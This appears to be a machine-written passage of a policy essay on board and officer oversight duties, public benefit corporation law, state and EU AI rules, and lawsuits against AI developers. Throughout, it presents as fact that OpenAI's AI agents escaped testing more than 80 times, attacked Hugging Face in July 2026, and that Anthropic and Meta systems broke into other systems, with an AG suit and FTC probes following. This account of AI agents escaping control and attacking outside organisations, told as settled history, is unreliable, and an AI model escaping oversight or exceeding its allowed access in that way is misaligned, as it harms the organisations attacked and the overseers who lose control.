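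In January 2023, the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that the duty of oversight also applies to officers, the senior managers who run a company. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had consciously ignored signs of widespread harassment, and the court let the claim proceed (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). An officer's duty depends on the job, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023). A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while a head of research would answer mainly for research.

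In March 2023 the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) reported. The directors had responded to the warnings, and a weak response is not the same as bad faith. The two rulings suggest that an executive at an AI company could breach the duty by deliberately doing nothing after learning that AI agents had escaped a test, even if directors who heard nothing about it did not breach it.

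### What a plaintiff has to show

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A shareholder who wants to bring it on the company's behalf normally has to:

1. obtain the board's minutes and papers, which shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect;
2. show that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue, often because most of the directors would be suing themselves;
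3. give specific facts that suggest bad faith, such as the absence of any reporting system;
4. show that the failure cost the company money.

Most claims fail before trial because the shareholder cannot show bad faith or cannot overcome the board's right to decide whether the company sues. A founder's power can help the shareholder, since directors who depend on the founder may be unable to judge a claim against the founder fairly. Being nominated by the founder does not by itself prove that a director is dependent.

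Directors who know little are hard to sue if the company has a reporting system. If OpenAI's safety committee did not act because it heard nothing about the escaped AI agents before July 2026, its members would have a defence, because they did not deliberately ignore the agents.

Recovery in an oversight suit is also limited to the company's own losses, and the money goes to the company. If a model's failure costs outsiders $19 billion and its developer $1 billion, the suit can recover at most the $1 billion. Shareholders can recover nothing over a near miss that costs the company nothing, however alarming it was.

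Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight to breaches of law rather than bad business judgement. In 2009 a court dismissed most of a case in which shareholders accused Citigroup's directors of overlooking the danger of subprime mortgages. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, but until recently hardly any law dealt specifically with catastrophic risks from AI. New state laws on AI safety may therefore have more effect than their fines alone would, because directors who ignore them also risk an oversight claim.

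The Blue Bell and Boeing cases give a fair idea of what a reporting system for AI safety would have to contain:

| What went wrong at Blue Bell or Boeing | What an AI company's board would need |
|---|---|
| No committee responsible for product safety | A committee whose written duties cover training and internal use as well as release |
| No regular process for managers to report | A list of events that staff must report within a set time, such as an unauthorised connection to the internet |
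| No schedule for discussing safety | Fixed meetings, plus one before each large training run |
| Warnings stopped with managers | Test results and complaints that reach directors without going through the chief executive |
| The board was slow to investigate after a disaster | A record of each warning, the board's response and the person responsible for following it up |

A court would probably accept much less than this, because the minimum standard requires only that directors try. A board could meet with a safety committee four times a year, receive reassuring summaries and still meet that standard.

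CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that directors should keep records of their work that they can show to shareholders who demand them. These records help a board prove it was careful, but the practice may also tempt a nervous board to hold formal discussions mainly for the minutes.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

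Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have the same duty of oversight as other directors. They must also weigh profit against the interests of the people the company affects. But they owe those people no duty under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, so those people cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong.

Shareholders can bring such a suit only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than a 2% stake. At OpenAI Group, 2% is worth about $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft qualify, but few other investors can hold that much.

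Anthropic's listing reduced the shareholding needed to sue its directors. Shortly before the listing, the required 2% stake was worth about $19 billion, and only the largest investors and perhaps a few founders owned that much. Now anyone with $2 million of shares meets the size requirement, and that probably includes many employees. An employee who thought the board had sacrificed safety for profit could, in principle, take the directors to court.

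She would probably lose, as would an investor who sued over a costly delay, because the law accepts almost any balance struck by informed and disinterested directors. Owning shares is not in itself a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict does not act in bad faith merely by getting the balance wrong. This matters because charters commonly exempt directors from paying damages for mistakes made in good faith.

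A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose. The report must contain goals, standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of success. The board chooses the goals and standards, so it could commit to something measurable, such as the share of models that outside testers examined before release, or to something vague. The company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

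### Controlling shareholders, and SpaceX's move to Texas

Delaware relaxed its rules for controlling shareholders in March 2025. Under the revised section 144, a person who holds most of the votes, or who can choose most of the directors, is a controlling shareholder. So is someone with at least a third of the votes who also has managerial authority and, in effect, the power of a majority holder. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation appear to qualify because they choose most of the directors. Altman does not qualify because he has no such votes.

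When a controlling shareholder does business with the company, the deal now generally survives a legal challenge if independent-minded directors on an informed committee approve it, disinterested shareholders vote for it, or it is fair. Previously, courts generally deferred to such a deal only if it had both the committee's approval and the shareholders' vote. Controlling shareholders also no longer owe damages for carelessness alone in that role.

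These rules would apply if a controlling founder had the company rent computers from another of the founder's businesses. They have little to do with a hasty release, which benefits shareholders in proportion to their holdings. But the same reform limited the records shareholders can usually inspect, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so emails in which staff warned an executive will be harder to obtain. Directors who are worried about a model therefore have more reason to make sure the minutes record their questions and the answers.

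Delaware law does not govern SpaceX on these matters, because the company moved its legal home to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. A Texas law from 2025 protects directors and officers of listed companies unless a plaintiff can prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Proving only that a board failed to set up a reporting system might not be enough.

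Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. If SpaceX set the threshold at 3%, as it has for shareholder proposals, very few holders other than Musk could bring such a suit against him.

### Who is responsible, and what the board sees

Company law leaves the details of safety oversight to directors. Recent AI rules are more specific, though most regulate the company as a whole and let it decide who does what.

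California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice, but they can choose who is in charge. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

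The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest into a company's internal organisation. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter divides responsibility for the gravest risks into four jobs:

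- Oversight of the whole process, which a board committee or another independent body can do.
- Ownership of the risks, which falls to the executives who run research and products.
- Support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not also run those activities.
- Assurance, in which internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, tell the board whether the process works.

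This division is close to the three lines of defence that banks use. It counts as suitable, though a company may use another arrangement if it can justify it. Jared Kaplan's two posts at Anthropic fit this division poorly, because in one he checks risks that he helps create in the other.

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk a way to raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every three months. This is the law's only rule about what directors must be told. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the complaint with that person. A similar rule in 2023 would have given OpenAI's directors a regular source of complaints instead of a secret memo from a colleague.

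The rule covers complaints but not test results, and three months is a long time in AI development. It also depends on employees recognising a problem, which the OpenAI team that misunderstood its AI agents' messages in May 2026 might not have done.

### Who checks, and who hears of failure

California requires companies to explain how they use outside evaluators but does not make them hire any. The EU code expects independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audits will be more useful to a board if the directors choose the auditor and receive the full report. If the chief executive's staff manage the whole process, the audit could become another document that the board sees only in summary.

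California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

The definition of an incident determines how much these deadlines reveal. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53.

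California's SB 53 requires companies to report to a state office, not to their own boards. An executive who has to notify the state will usually find it awkward not to tell the directors too, which may be the rule's most useful effect on delegation. The fines alone are unlikely to change much, because the law allows at most $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

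There is no comparable federal statute. Major AI companies have signed a responsible development agreement organised by the White House, but it is not binding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted.

### An attorney general's power over a charity

State attorneys general supervise charities such as the OpenAI Foundation because the people a charity serves are usually too many and too hard to identify to supervise it themselves. An attorney general can demand records, oppose a transfer of the charity's property and ask a court to remove directors who neglect their duties.

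The OpenAI Foundation's most valuable assets are its stake in OpenAI Group and its power to choose that company's directors. If the Foundation's directors never used that power, even when the company was endangering the mission, an attorney general could argue that they were wasting assets they held for the public. The attorney general has no authority to run the company and would have to act through the Foundation or a court.

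In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. They were in a strong position to set conditions because they were then reviewing the company's plan to reorganise. OpenAI's lawyers had written to California that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

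After the reorganisation, the officials could no longer withhold approval, so they now depend on monitoring and lawsuits. A coalition of outside groups has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the 2025 agreement protect it well enough against conflicts of interest. The Economic Security Project published the request.

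Suing OpenAI or Anthropic could also hurt Bonta, California's elected attorney general, politically. The state's budget has moved from deficit to surplus partly because of the AI boom. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies.

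### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued anyway. His office announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed parties the state could identify later, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

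The complaint claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safety measures and letting AI agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

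Bonta blames OpenAI's "internal culture", which he says puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that AI agents had escaped before the July attack, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up.

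Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean that there were 80 cyberattacks. The two figures may also rest on different definitions, since a company might disclose only incidents that affected somebody else. But OpenAI will have to explain the gap because, as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* noted, it had promised in September to lean towards disclosure even when an incident's significance was uncertain.

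OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own AI systems. Their reports make OpenAI less unusual but do not answer the claim that it misled the public.

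California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though the state could count violations in other ways. California also wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profit from the conduct, and these remedies could cost far more.

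Suing the Foundation is awkward for an official who protects charities, because any penalty would come out of money meant for charitable work. But the suit also treats the Foundation as having real responsibility for the company, beyond making grants. Both claims rest on general laws that apply to any business. Unlike a shareholder with an oversight claim, California does not have to prove that a particular director acted in bad faith.

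The case could also reveal how OpenAI's delegation worked. If it goes ahead, each side will normally have to hand over relevant documents, which might show when the safety committee first heard about the escapes. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Florida has sued both Altman and OpenAI over ChatGPT, accusing them of hiding risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's case does not name Altman as a defendant. Suing a chief executive personally could change the executive's incentives more than suing the company, whose shareholders bear most of the cost. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency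 From OpenAI*.

### Executives under questioning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026 it demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also sought marketing materials. These would let it compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

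Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It did not confirm whether it had done the same at OpenAI, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that people at other AI companies, which the agency did not name, also received demands.

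A chief executive can decide what goes into the board's papers but has much less control over what a regulator asks when it demands testimony, and lying to a federal investigator is a crime. Directors could ask for a copy of what the company gives the FTC and compare it with what they were told. However, the FTC's task is to protect consumers, so it may take little interest in a dangerous training run that no customer knew about and no advertisement mentioned.

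### Paperwork or evidence

Critics can fairly object that rules like SB 53 mainly produce paperwork. A company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can loosen the framework later. Most of the big developers had published frameworks before any law required them, and Stelling and colleagues gave most of those frameworks low marks. Blue Bell's record shows that a company can complete a regulator's checks while its directors do not monitor safety.

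A company cannot easily explain away documents it wrote before an accident. Boeing's shareholders built their case largely on the board's own records, and California's count of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI. A published framework gives a court a standard that the company chose, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The earlier release example gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. The executive loses 8 if a model fails and gains 1.2 from releasing it, and so accepts risks up to 15%. Suppose a successful lawsuit would add 6 to the executive's loss. If poor records give the suit only a 10% chance of success, the expected loss from a failure rises to 8.6 and the threshold falls to 14%. If good records raise the chance to 50%, the expected loss is 11 and the threshold falls to about 11%, which is lower but still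 more than twice the 5% that would be best for everyone. If insurance covers the whole judgment, the threshold returns to 15%. Delaware lets companies buy such insurance even for losses they could not lawfully cover themselves.

Liability also gives people a reason to write less down. Lawyers may advise staff to describe an AI agent's escape vaguely or discuss it by phone, because a frank report could end up in a lawsuit. A duty to report defined events, with penalties for hiding them, reduces this temptation but cannot remove it. Lawsuits deter best where harm is common and moderate, because a company can learn from the first few cases. They offer much less protection against a catastrophe that could bankrupt the developer or leave no working court to hear the claim.

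Fan and Nguyen would amend company law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. This would fill an obvious gap at a company like SpaceX. But OpenAI already had such a committee when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the risk committees that Congress imposed on American banks did not measurably reduce risk. A legal requirement would do more if it also specified which events managers must report to the committee, how quickly, and what staff the committee may hire without asking the chief executive.
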